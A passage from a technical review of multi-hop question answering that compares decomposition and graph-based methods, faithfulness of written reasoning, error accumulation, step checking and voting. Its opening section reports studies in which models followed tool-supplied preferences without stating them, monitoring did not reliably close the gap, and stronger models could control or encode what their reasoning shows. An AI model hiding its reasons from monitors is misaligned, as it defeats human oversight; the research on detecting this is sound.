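If half of the answers follow the preference and 30% of those state the decision, then hidden adoption, the share of all answers that follow the preference without stating the decision, is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close that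 gap.

The experiment concerned preferences rather than false facts, so it can't show how often a search-based system fails to disclose the influence of a bad document. But it suggests that tests with hints in the user's message may overstate how often such systems disclose what influenced their answers.

#### The newest models

The most capable models can do more without writing any steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that people could learn substantially less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier models, and that GPT-6 Astra could complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. It was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. A model would probably need that ability to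 hide its reasons deliberately, but having it doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models.

Davies and Bearman argue that no single test is enough, because written reasoning can be unfaithful in three ways:

- The model chooses an answer and then writes a justification. Hints can expose this if the text leaves out something that changed the answer.
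- The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Cutting or corrupting the text can help to detect this.
- The model encodes information in its choice of words. Rewording the text without changing its meaning should then make the model less accurate.

None of the three companies published results from a set of tests covering all of these. The 2023 comparison covered the first two but not rewording, so the model may have depended partly on the exact wording of its sub-questions.

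### Does training for faithful steps cost accuracy?

When Radhakrishnan and colleagues switched from a chain of thought to factored decomposition, accuracy fell by 4.2 points. They changed only the prompts and were unsure whether the trade-off would persist after training. Two studies from 2026 trained models to write more faithful reasoning, but defined "faithful" very differently.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used the kinds of test described above to train three small models. They had the models write several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every version of the experiment, by an average of 6 to 8 points. It hardly changed on LogiQA, which has harder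 logic questions. Making the models more sensitive to the text they wrote therefore didn't require a loss of accuracy.

But success on one test didn't reliably carry over to the others. When Sun and colleagues trained models to respond to inserted mistakes, the models' scores on the rewording test fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model that reacts strongly to changes in its reasoning may also react to changes that don't affect the meaning. So the large advantage sub-questions had on inserted mistakes in 2023 might not extend to other aspects of faithfulness.

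Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, studied multi-hop questions directly. Their method, CRAFT, trains a model to write a plan made of sub-questions, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and its answer. The model earns rewards for the right format, the right documents and the right answer. It earns another reward when a separate language model, the judge, finds that:

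- the reasoning follows the plan;
- it cites only the listed documents;
- those documents support its claims;
- the answer follows from the reasoning.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The consistency rate, which the paper calls faithfulness, is the share of written traces that the judge accepted overall. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia.

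| Dataset and score | Before training | Trained without the judge's reward | Trained with the judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, exact match | 35.8 | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| MuSiQue, consistency rate | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 56.5 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| HotpotQA, consistency rate | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | 57.9 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, consistency rate | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

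Accuracy and consistency rose together, but most of both gains came from the ordinary rewards. The judge's reward added less than two points to each exact match score in the table. The benefit also depends on the size of the model, since a version with half a billion parameters couldn't handle the full format and got almost every answer wrong.

The same judge supplied the reward and the final consistency score, so the model could have learned to score well with that judge without becoming more consistent. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93% of the individual checks in a sample of 500 MuSiQue traces, which reduces this concern.

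A consistent trace may not be one the model used. Liu and colleagues define a trace as faithful if its parts agree and the documents support it, so a model that found "1966" by a shortcut and then wrote a tidy plan, correct citations and a valid argument would still count as fully faithful. There is some indirect evidence that the text CRAFT writes does contribute to its answers. A version trained to give only an answer scored 60.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 78.2 for the version that wrote the full trace, although the gap was only about three points on MuSiQue. A more direct test would be to insert a false sub-answer into a CRAFT trace and see whether the final answer changes.

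The two studies' results suggest that consistent reasoning needn't reduce accuracy. But neither study trained a model to answer its sub-questions in separate contexts, so they don't show whether training could recover the 4.2 points that factored decomposition lost.

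## Do errors accumulate along an explicit route, and can they be contained?

Factored decomposition's lower accuracy fits a common objection to explicit routes, which is that every extra step is another chance to go wrong. If a model gets each of four steps right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets all four right is:

0.9⁴ = 65.6%

A failed chain can still reach the right answer, for instance if the model names the wrong university but that one also dates from 1966. If a fifth of the failed chains do this, accuracy is 65.6% + 0.2 × 34.4% = 72.5%.

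Repeating the steps helps more. If the model tries each step three times, independently, and keeps the majority answer, each step is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, and all four are right with probability 0.972⁴ = 89.3%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic around and calculate the number of steps, H, at which the chance of a perfect chain falls to s:

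H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), H is about 7 steps if each step is right 90% of the time, and about 69 if each is right 99% of the time. Most multi-hop questions take two to four hops, so errors should accumulate much less than they do for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

### When the steps are not independent

Some questions may be hard at every step and others easy throughout. Suppose the model gets every step right on half of the questions, and gets each step right 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 90% per step, but it gets all four steps right on 70.5% of questions instead of 65.6%. This dependence makes chains more reliable than the simple calculation suggests.

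Dependence between repeated tries has the opposite effect. If the only document a system finds places Gebbie at Columbia, the system will probably answer "Columbia" all three times. If half of the model's errors repeat in this way, majority voting raises the four-step figure to 78.9% instead of 89.3%.

Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

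The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though they were scored only on whether they updated the previous total correctly. Larger models had the same problem, but versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering did not. Deleting the earlier turns from the context helped the other models.

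Factored decomposition had lower accuracy in the 2023 experiment, but it prevents one way that errors spread. The model answers each sub-question in a separate call, without seeing the earlier steps, so it can't continue a pattern of mistakes in them. A sub-question can still contain a wrong name from an earlier answer.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a simpler task in which the model adds one to a written counter at every step. The counter stayed correct where the running total had gone wrong, because the total requires a lookup and a two-digit addition each time.

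### Is decomposition much less accurate?

The arithmetic doesn't show which family is more accurate, because models that answer directly also make mistakes. The HotpotQA scores that Li and colleagues report don't support their claim that decomposition usually performs "much worse", since DFGN leads DecompRC by only 0.46 points on exact match and trails it by 0.29 on F1.

HotpotQA is an easy test for decomposition, though. Its questions take at most two hops, many have shortcuts, and DecompRC can use the original question when its sub-questions don't help. But the direct and decomposition-based models were also within about three points of each other on MuSiQue, which includes questions with more hops and has fewer shortcuts.

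*GRASP* includes a more recent comparison, in which Gemini 3 Flash answered questions after either a single search or a separate search for each sub-question. Searching by sub-question raised F1 from 42.0 to 73.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 70.2 to 72.2 on HotpotQA, but lowered it from 46.6 to 43.8 on MuSiQue. The paper attributes the drop on MuSiQue to bad decompositions whose errors carried through the chain. The comparison didn't test graph networks, but it suggests that the harm from accumulated errors depends on the questions, and that better searches can outweigh it.

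### Where the errors start

A decomposition-based model can split the question badly. It can also answer a sub-question wrongly, for example by returning Columbia instead of Flinders. A sub-question can lack necessary context, as when it asks when "that university" was founded. Even if every sub-answer is right, the model can combine them wrongly.

*GRASP* reports a manual inspection of 50 wrong answers that its own system gave on MuSiQue:

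- 13 came from a bad plan, almost all of them on questions with three or four hops;
- 23 came from a wrong sub-answer even though the system had found enough evidence;
- 8 came from a failure to find the evidence;
- 6 came from faults in the dataset, such as confusing two people called Francis Bacon.

In the 23 cases of bad judgement, the model often chose the most prominent candidate in the evidence, answered at the wrong level of detail, relied on its memory instead of the document, or misread the sub-question. Most of these errors occurred in the second and third steps.

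The paper also checked whether each plan had as many steps as the question had hops.

| Hops | Plans with the right number of steps | Exact match when the number was right | Exact match when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.4% | 57.2% | 47.3% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| 4 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.7% |

Overall, exact match was nearly 9 points higher when the plan had the right number of steps. But part of that gap exists because long questions are harder and also more likely to get a plan with the wrong number of steps. Among questions with three or four hops, the gap was only one or two points. A plan with the right number of steps can still contain the wrong sub-questions.

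Other systems have different weak points. In *PRoH* (2025), which plans sub-questions and searches a type of knowledge graph, 43% of errors arose in generating the final answer from scattered evidence and 33% in planning. *PRISM* (2025) attributes only 8% of errors to decomposition, for example when sub-questions were too fine-grained. The error categories differ too much to compare directly, but poor decomposition was not the largest source of error in any of the three systems.

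None of these counts measures missing context separately. Some of it is probably counted as failed retrieval, since a search for "that university" finds nothing useful. Lee and Lim's system prevents this by inserting each name before it searches, but it also sets the number of sub-questions before answering any of them. If that number is too low, the chain could end before the last hop.

### How much damage an early error does

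*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides 967 four-hop questions with a reference answer for every step. One asks which political party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida* a certain number of years before 1968, where that number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven candidates. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. Every question includes some mathematics, and both the steps and the full questions are multiple choice with four options.

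The table compares accuracy on each step, given correct answers to the earlier steps, with accuracy on the full question. The "predicted" column shows the product of the four step accuracies, which assumes that the steps are independent.

| Model | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Predicted | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 85–87% | 66.1% | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 87–91% | 68.5% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
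| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct answer | 86–89% | 66.2% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93–96% | 79.6% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93–96% | 80.1% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 92–96% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 72.6% |

The simple multiplication is a reasonable guide, but it underestimates accuracy in every row, by up to 7.5 points. Lucky guesses among the four options could explain much of the difference.

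Gu and colleagues also had each model build on its own earlier answers. With direct answers, the average error rate on step 4 was 33.0%, compared with about 28% when the model received correct earlier answers, a difference of 4.7 points. Most of the errors on step 4 therefore came from the difficulty of the step itself rather than from earlier mistakes. The multiple-choice format probably keeps this difference small, because a model with the wrong country can still choose the right party if only one option fits the date.

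Combining the answers was a larger problem. Even when models could answer all four sub-questions separately, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning. A chain of thought raised this by 21.9 points. It made no real difference when the models had three of the four facts wrong, so writing out the steps helps combine facts but doesn't supply missing ones.

Errors in long reasoning chains can be concentrated in a few types. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested four small language models on symbolic, arithmetic and coding tasks with up to 50 steps. Accuracy fell sharply as the tasks grew longer, but one or two types of mistake accounted for most of the fall. In a 50-step task about tracking people's actions, 78.6% of the errors involved recalling the wrong name. The frequency of other mistakes barely changed. If question answering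 follows the same pattern, checking for the most common mistake could prevent a large share of the failures.

The effect of an error also depends on its source. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted false information into HotpotQA questions handled by teams of language-model agents. They tested six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a vote and a debate, with three Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the false information, compared with a fall of about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

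The second result is encouraging, but it may not apply to a strict chain of sub-questions. In Yu and colleagues' teams of agents, the other agents still had the correct input and could outweigh the mistake. If the first step of the Gebbie question returns Columbia, the next call receives only a question about Columbia. The first result applies more directly to such a chain, because a false document that several steps retrieve can mislead all of them.

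Splitting work between agents can also lose information without introducing false statements. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a tree of research agents in which each agent summarises its findings for the one above. Using records of real research agents, the paper estimates that a finding survives one summary 57.1% of the time and that agents misunderstand about 6.1% of the briefs they receive. By these estimates, each additional level keeps 0.571 × 0.939 = 53.6% of the findings that would otherwise reach the top.

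In return, the top agent reads less material that could mislead it. With 100 findings, a single agent reads all 100, while the top agent in a two-level tree reads ten summaries. A mistake that stays in a lower agent's context disappears when that agent finishes. The estimated loss is probably too high for sub-question answering, where an agent often needs to pass on only a short name. The estimate also counts a search result as lost if the agent doesn't mention it in its next turn, even when the result was useless.

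### Graph pipelines have steps too

A graph-based model keeps several candidate bridge entities as it reasons. If DFGN gives Columbia a weight of 0.6 and Flinders 0.4, both continue to send messages, and later evidence can still favour Flinders. This is an advantage over a chain that selects only Columbia, but it applies only inside the graph network. The earlier stages make firm choices, so an entity that DFGN's entity finder misses never enters the graph.

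Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, measured how errors pass through GNN-RAG, which has four stages:

1. An entity linker matches names in the question to entries in a knowledge graph.
2. Personalized PageRank selects a subgraph around those entries.
3. A graph network finds likely answers in the subgraph.
4. A language model writes the final answer.

Researchers reworded questions and checked against the knowledge graph that the answers stayed the same. One method reversed the order of the hops, added an unnecessary condition, or used another name for an intermediate entity. Reversing the hops in the Gebbie question might give "What year saw the founding of the university where Kristine Moore Gebbie is a professor?" On CWQ, the set of complex questions about a knowledge graph, this rewording lowered exact match from 52.9% to 0.68%.

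To find the stage responsible, Kumar and Mishra gave the graph network the reworded question with the original subgraph. Exact match returned to 52.76%. The loss therefore divides as follows:

loss from the subgraph = 52.76 − 0.68 = 52.08 points

loss from the graph network = 52.90 − 52.76 = 0.14 points

The right answer was still in the subgraph for 74% of the reworded questions, but the path to it was usually missing. An engineer who checked only whether 1966 was in the subgraph would wrongly conclude that retrieval had worked.

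The 52-point loss in the first test probably overstates the effect of rewording. In a second test, Kumar and Mishra replaced the wording of a relation with a synonym, and exact match fell to 20.3%. They attribute this drop to differences between subgraphs built from reference entities and subgraphs built from entities chosen by an automatic linker, not to the synonyms. The first test used the same linker, so some of its loss may have the same cause. The size of the loss also depends on how the system selects its subgraph. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, GNN-RAG used a simpler selection method and lost only 6.9 points when the questions were reworded.

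Entity linking can fail separately. Adding an extra entity to MetaQA questions lowered accuracy by up to 22.7 points with an automatic linker, but by only 0.9 points with the reference entities. Message passing can also fail. A different graph network lost almost 11 points on reworded WebQSP questions, even when given the original subgraph.

### Where an engineer can find and fix an error

Much of a graph pipeline is readable because its early stages produce lists of names and facts. Graph-based and decomposition-based methods differ most in the middle of the process.

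| Stage | What an engineer can read | How to correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | The sub-questions | Rewrite one and run the later steps again |
| Finding evidence for a sub-question | The search query and the documents | Add a missing name or search again |
| Answering a sub-question | The answer and often its source, but not the model's computation | Replace the answer and run the later steps again |
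| Combining sub-answers | The sub-answers and the result | Apply a fixed rule, or ask the model again |
| Linking entities | The entries matched to the question | Replace an entry and rebuild the subgraph |
| Selecting a subgraph | The facts and the paths between them | Add the missing facts or path |
| Passing messages | Vectors and weights without a stated meaning | Change the graph or retrain, since no single value stands for the bridge entity |

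Kumar and Mishra's results include an example of such a correction. When they gave a language model predicted relation paths and the graph network's candidate answers, 51.4% of its top answers to the reworded questions were right, without further training.

Finding the step where an error began is harder than reading the steps, because one bad step makes the later ones look bad too. Yu and colleagues estimate how much of each agent's decline comes from the agents before it, and subtract that part:

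unexplained decline = own decline − Σ (weight × decline of each earlier agent)

Suppose the first agent's score falls by 0.5 and the second's by 0.4. If 80% of the first agent's decline normally passes to the second, the first explains all of the second's decline, so an engineer should repair the first. In tests where researchers disabled one agent, tracing declines this way identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest local change. In a separate test, restoring the selected agent's instructions raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32.

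### Checking each step

A check can stop an error before the next step uses it. Suppose each try at a sub-question is right 90% of the time, and a checker catches 80% of wrong answers, never rejects a right one, and allows one retry. Each step is then right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 97.2%. A majority vote over three tries gives the same accuracy, but with the checker the system rarely needs a second try.

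*THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) applies three checks to each hop. A text search checks that the evidence mentions the right entity. A language model then checks whether the sub-answer is the right type of thing and whether the evidence supports it. If a check fails, the system searches again or rewrites the sub-question. After repeated failures, it revises the whole plan, including earlier steps. *GRASP*'s system can also repeat a search, but it can't revise a sub-answer it has already accepted.

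With GPT-3.5 Turbo, THOR scored 48.5% exact match on MuSiQue. Replacing its planning module with a single language model that couldn't make repairs lowered the score by 20.1 points. This change removed both the planning and the repairs, so the result doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

Checking works only if the checker can detect the mistake. A passage about Gebbie's chair at Columbia mentions Gebbie, names a university, and supports the answer "Columbia". It could pass all three of THOR's checks unless the language model detected that she had since left. Asking a model to check its own work may not be enough either, since Sinha and colleagues found that this didn't fully stop earlier errors from causing later ones.

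Another option is to leave a sub-question unanswered. If the documents don't answer a sub-question, *Hi-Q* marks it as unresolved and refines it instead of passing on a guess. This offers no protection when the documents contain a convincing wrong answer. *Hi-Q* also tried splitting each of 1,000 MuSiQue questions in several ways and voting on the final answers. This helped only slightly, which the paper interprets as evidence that early splitting errors rarely survive. It could also mean that the alternative splits led to the same mistakes.

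### Voting on each step

Voting has worked on a task with over a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move from the current position and a fixed strategy. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted.

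If a single try is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes gives the right answer with probability:

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.9 and a lead of k = 3, each step is right 99.86% of the time, and a four-step chain succeeds 99.5% of the time. The method works for very long tasks because the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If one try in a thousand is wrong, a lead of three gives about a 99.9% chance of getting all million moves right.

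The formula assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step and that separate attempts fail independently. The second assumption seemed reasonable for this puzzle, because in two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the size of each step in advance, so the model did not have to work out how to split the task.

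Multi-hop questions often violate these assumptions. If the retrieved document names Columbia, more votes will make the system more confident in Columbia. Voting should work better when each attempt searches for evidence separately, but the same misleading page may appear every time. Voting on sub-answers also can't correct a sub-question about the wrong thing.

### Rewarding good steps in training

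Training can reduce errors. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain that reaches 1966 through the wrong university gets the same reward as a correct one. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) addresses this with a separate model that checks whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved documents.

To train the judge, they had a larger language model label the steps in 31,728 attempts at HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions. They then generated alternative next steps and ranked them:

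value of a step = quality of the answers it leads to + α × judge's verdict

The verdict is 1 for a sound step and 0 for a flawed one, and α sets how much the verdict counts. The researchers trained the question-answering model to prefer the higher-valued steps. They kept the steps that followed an error because a new search can correct the chain.

The trained model averaged 34.5% exact match on five datasets, compared with 32.7% for a version trained without the judge. But the pattern of gains doesn't fit error accumulation very well. Exact match rose by 2.0 points on PopQA, which has one-hop questions, but by only 0.2 on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. The judge may therefore have improved individual searches and answers more than it stopped errors from spreading.

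This method also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge accepts an outdated page as support for "Columbia", training will reinforce the mistake.

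## Can one system combine a graph with a readable route?

DFGN is hard to correct because it spreads the bridge entity across vectors that have no stated meaning. A graph-based model can instead move a single score per entity along named relations, so that readers can see the reasoning in the graph.

Systems that combine a graph with a readable route differ mainly in whether they must derive the answer from that route. Changing a step can change the answer in a system that must do so, but not in one that produces the route and the answer separately. Many recent systems fall between these extremes, because a language model receives the route along with other material and may or may not use it.

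### Routes that carry the answer

Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2018), in *An Interpretable Reasoning Network for Multi-Relation Question Answering*, built an early system of this kind for knowledge graphs. It keeps a question vector q, which starts as the sum of the question's word vectors, and a state vector s, which starts as the vector of the entity named in the question. At each hop, it gives every relation j a probability g(j) based on q and s, and then calculates:

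r = Σ g(j) r(j), summed over every relation j

q′ = q − A r

s′ = s + B r

Here r(j) is the vector for relation j, and A and B are learned matrices. For the Gebbie question, the first relation should be "works at". Subtracting it from q makes the network less likely to analyse "is a professor at" again, so the second relation should be "founded in". A special relation signals when to stop, and the network returns the entity that best matches the last state.

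The network can also name an entity at each earlier hop, such as Flinders University. But the next hop uses only q′ and s′, so replacing "Flinders University" with "Columbia" in the display would have no effect. The displayed entity can therefore mislead a reader who is diagnosing an error. When the network failed on a question about where a child of Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. died, it displayed Rosemary Kennedy as the intermediate entity. The knowledge graph doesn't record her death, so a reader would probably blame that choice, but the network never passed her name to the next hop.

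The relations affect the answer. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the predicted relations with the correct ones, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.4 points on four sets of questions. On one set of two-hop questions, it rose from 96.0% to 98.0%, even though the network's top-ranked relation was already right at both hops. This is probably because r blends all the relations, while the display shows only the one that contributes most. A stronger test would be to insert a wrong relation and check whether the answer changes to match.

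The network also doesn't check that its steps exist in the graph. When the researchers removed half of the graph's facts, accuracy on the same two-hop questions fell only to 93.7%. This is useful when a graph is incomplete, but it means the displayed route can include a fact the graph doesn't contain.

#### Moving scores along relations

Shi, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *TransferNet*, kept the calculation on the graph. Every entity has a score from 0 to 1. The entity named in the question starts at 1 and the others start at 0. At each step, the model focuses on part of the question, gives each relation a probability, and updates the scores:

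a′(j) = Σ a(i) × W(i,j), summed over every entity i

Here a(i) is the old score of entity i, and W(i,j) is the probability of the relation on the edge from i to j. The model caps scores at 1. It estimates from the question how many hops are needed, and uses these estimates to weight the average of the scores from the different steps.

Suppose that in step 1 the model focuses on "is a professor at" and gives "works at" a probability of 0.9. In step 2 it focuses on "founded in what year" and gives "founded in" 0.9 and "located in" 0.08. It puts a weight of 0.1 on the question having one hop and 0.9 on it having two. Leaving out the reversed edges that TransferNet adds, the scores are:

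| | Gebbie | Flinders | 1966 | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Weighted average | 0 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

The model answers 1966. Swapping the probabilities of "founded in" and "located in" in step 2 gives Adelaide 0.73 and makes it the answer. Moving the 0.9 from Flinders to Columbia after step 1 instead changes the answer to Columbia's founding year. Anyone with the table can work out both results before running the model again. The scores can also reveal an ambiguity. If the graph listed both of Gebbie's jobs under "works at", both universities would score 0.9 and their founding years would tie.

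The network that turns the question into relation probabilities remains opaque. If it mistakenly gave "located in" a probability of 0.9, a person would see the mistake but not its cause. TransferNet also learns from final answers, without labels for the relations in between, so it could learn to follow an unintended relation that happens to lead to the right answers. The displayed route would then faithfully show the steps the model took, but those steps would be the wrong way to answer the question.

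This readability did not cost accuracy. The table compares TransferNet with PullNet, which uses a graph neural network.

| Questions | PullNet | TransferNet |
|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, two hops | 99.9% | 100% |
| MetaQA, three hops | 91.4% | 100% |
| WebQSP | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| CWQ | 47.2% | 48.6% |

MetaQA is an easy test for TransferNet because its questions come from a few dozen templates and its graph has only nine relations. The results on WebQSP and CWQ are more informative, and TransferNet's lead there is small.

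TransferNet can also use sentences as relations, but then part of the answer bypasses the route. For example, one edge might record that Harry Potter "was published in" the United Kingdom and another that it "was published in" 1997. The wording is the same, so both entities get the same score. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply each entity's final score by a "language mask", a number that the model calculates from the question alone. If the question begins with "where", the mask for 1997 should be low. Removing the mask lowered average accuracy on the text version of MetaQA from 95.8% to 62.1%. A person can read the mask's values, but they aren't a reasoning step, and because they depend only on the question, the model could learn to favour particular answers.

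#### Running the route as a query

In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), a language model chooses the relations instead. It builds a chain of them, going back when a choice looks wrong. The system then runs the chain as a database query and returns the result. For the Gebbie question, the chain would be "works at", then "founded in".

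Because the model chooses relations and not entities, it doesn't have to discard candidates. One of the paper's example questions is which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. A system that keeps only three entities per step would drop 94 of the 97 winners. The paper's system keeps all 97, then uses a second chain to check which directors are American. Earlier systems often left that check to the language model's memory.

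If a chain fails, the system falls back on memory, either to filter the query's results or to answer outright. To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues score each answer 1 if it came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model used its memory to select from the graph's results, and 0 if it came from memory alone. With GPT-4.1-mini on CWQ, their system averaged 69.1 out of 100, compared with 30.3 for ToG and 37.1 for PoG, two earlier systems. It also had the highest F1 of the three. The displayed chain fully determines the answer only when the system doesn't fall back, but the system logs every fallback, so a user could identify the answers to treat with caution.

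A route can determine the answer without being the intended route. In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had small language models move through a knowledge graph by choosing one available edge at a time. The models could not write their own answers. The researchers scored both the entity where each model stopped and how closely its path matched the intended one. The two scores sometimes ranked the models differently, so even here accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of the route.

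### Sub-questions written beside the answer

Li and colleagues took a different approach and added a module to DFGN that writes sub-questions. The question and paragraphs first go through a shared BERT encoder. DFGN's graph and answer layers turn the encoder's output into an answer, while a separate decoder, based on the language model GPT-2, turns the same output into two sub-questions. The researchers trained both parts together by adding their losses:

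total loss = answer loss + sub-question loss

They created the training sub-questions automatically with DecompRC's splitting method. The table shows the results on HotpotQA. The DFGN scores for bridge and comparison questions come from their own run of DFGN, which scored 55.46 overall.

| Score | DFGN | DFGN with the sub-question module |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all questions | 55.66 | 57.79 |
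| F1, all questions | 69.34 | 71.36 |
| Exact match, bridge questions | 53.38 | 56.24 |
| Exact match, comparison questions | 63.75 | 63.08 |
| Exact match with decoy text added | 48.08 | 52.34 |

The decoys, which follow Jiang and Bansal's method, reduced DFGN's exact match score by 7.6 points (13.6% of its original value) and the combined system's by 5.5 points (9.4%). Without decoys, the combined system was also more accurate than DecompRC, and the gain in exact match came from bridge questions.

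But these sub-questions aren't faithful explanations, because the system doesn't answer them or use them to compute its final answer. For the Gebbie question, the decoder might write the usual two sub-questions. If someone changed "Flinders" to "Columbia" in the second one, or switched the decoder off, the system would still answer 1966 with the same probability.

The module can still improve accuracy because it affects training. To write "Flinders" in the second sub-question, the decoder needs an encoder output that connects Gebbie to Flinders. Training therefore pushes the shared encoder to represent that connection, which may help the answer layers. In the Euromarche example, the decoder named Carrefour, which the original question doesn't mention. This suggests the encoder had identified the bridge entity, although GPT-2 might have learned the fact in pretraining. Either way, the answer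 layers could have found the number of hypermarkets by matching words in the text.

The smaller loss on decoy text suggests that the combined system relies less on shortcuts overall, but it doesn't show that the sub-questions describe how the system reached any particular answer. For a question about someone with the stage name Aladin, the decoder first wrote "His stage name Aladdin?" and then repeated almost the whole original question, so these sub-questions can't be the steps that produced the answer. Li and colleagues asked volunteers to work with the sub-questions, but that tests whether the text helps people, not whether the model used it.

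KIFGraph, the system in *Explicit Graph Reasoning Fusing Knowledge and Contextual Information for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), links its route more closely to its answer. It updates the nodes related to entities in the question first, then the remaining nodes, and displays a chain of the nodes that its mask hasn't filtered out. The mask and the update order are both part of the calculation, so the chain reflects part of how the system reached its answer. But the answer layers combine the graph with the encoded paragraphs, so they could still find "1966" in the text if the chain were wrong.

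### Sub-questions as graph searches

Newer systems combine the two methods mainly to find evidence. Kang and Li report that most of the graph-based retrievers they tested found the full chain of evidence for only 6–10% of three-hop MuSiQue questions. Most of these retrievers search once, starting from the entities in the question, and rarely get past the first bridge entity. A system that answers one sub-question at a time can start the next search from the entity it has just found.

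Ni, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *StepChain GraphRAG*, describe a system that would handle the Gebbie question roughly like this:

1. Split the question into sub-questions.
2. Retrieve passages for the first sub-question, and have a language model extract their entities and relations into a graph.
3. Start from the entities that best match the sub-question, follow edges up to two steps away, and write each path as text, such as "Gebbie, professor at, Flinders University".
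4. Give these paths to a language model, which answers the sub-question.
5. Add newly retrieved passages to the graph and repeat for the next sub-question.
6. Merge the sub-answers, then give the result and the original question to the language model for a final answer.

With GPT-4o, this system reached exact match scores of 66.7 on HotpotQA, 62.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 43.9 on MuSiQue, an average of 57.7. Graph retrieval alone averaged 22.1 and decomposition alone 36.3. A version with the graph and step-by-step reasoning but no decomposition averaged 50.1, so splitting the question added about 7.5 points.

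*STEM* (2026) also splits the question before searching a graph, but into linked statements instead of sub-questions. For a question about the stadium of the team whose mascot is Clutch the Bear, the statements share a placeholder for the unnamed team.

*HiGraAgent* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two language-model agents. The Seeker plans the sub-questions and decides what to do next. The Librarian searches a graph and the original passages, then answers each sub-question. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, as judged by a language model. Such judging is usually more lenient than exact match, so these scores aren't comparable with StepChain GraphRAG's.

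| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no documents | 54.7% | 39.0% | 22.5% |
| Graph search without sub-questions | 93.5% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| Sub-questions without a graph | 92.0% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Sub-questions and graph search | 93.1% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

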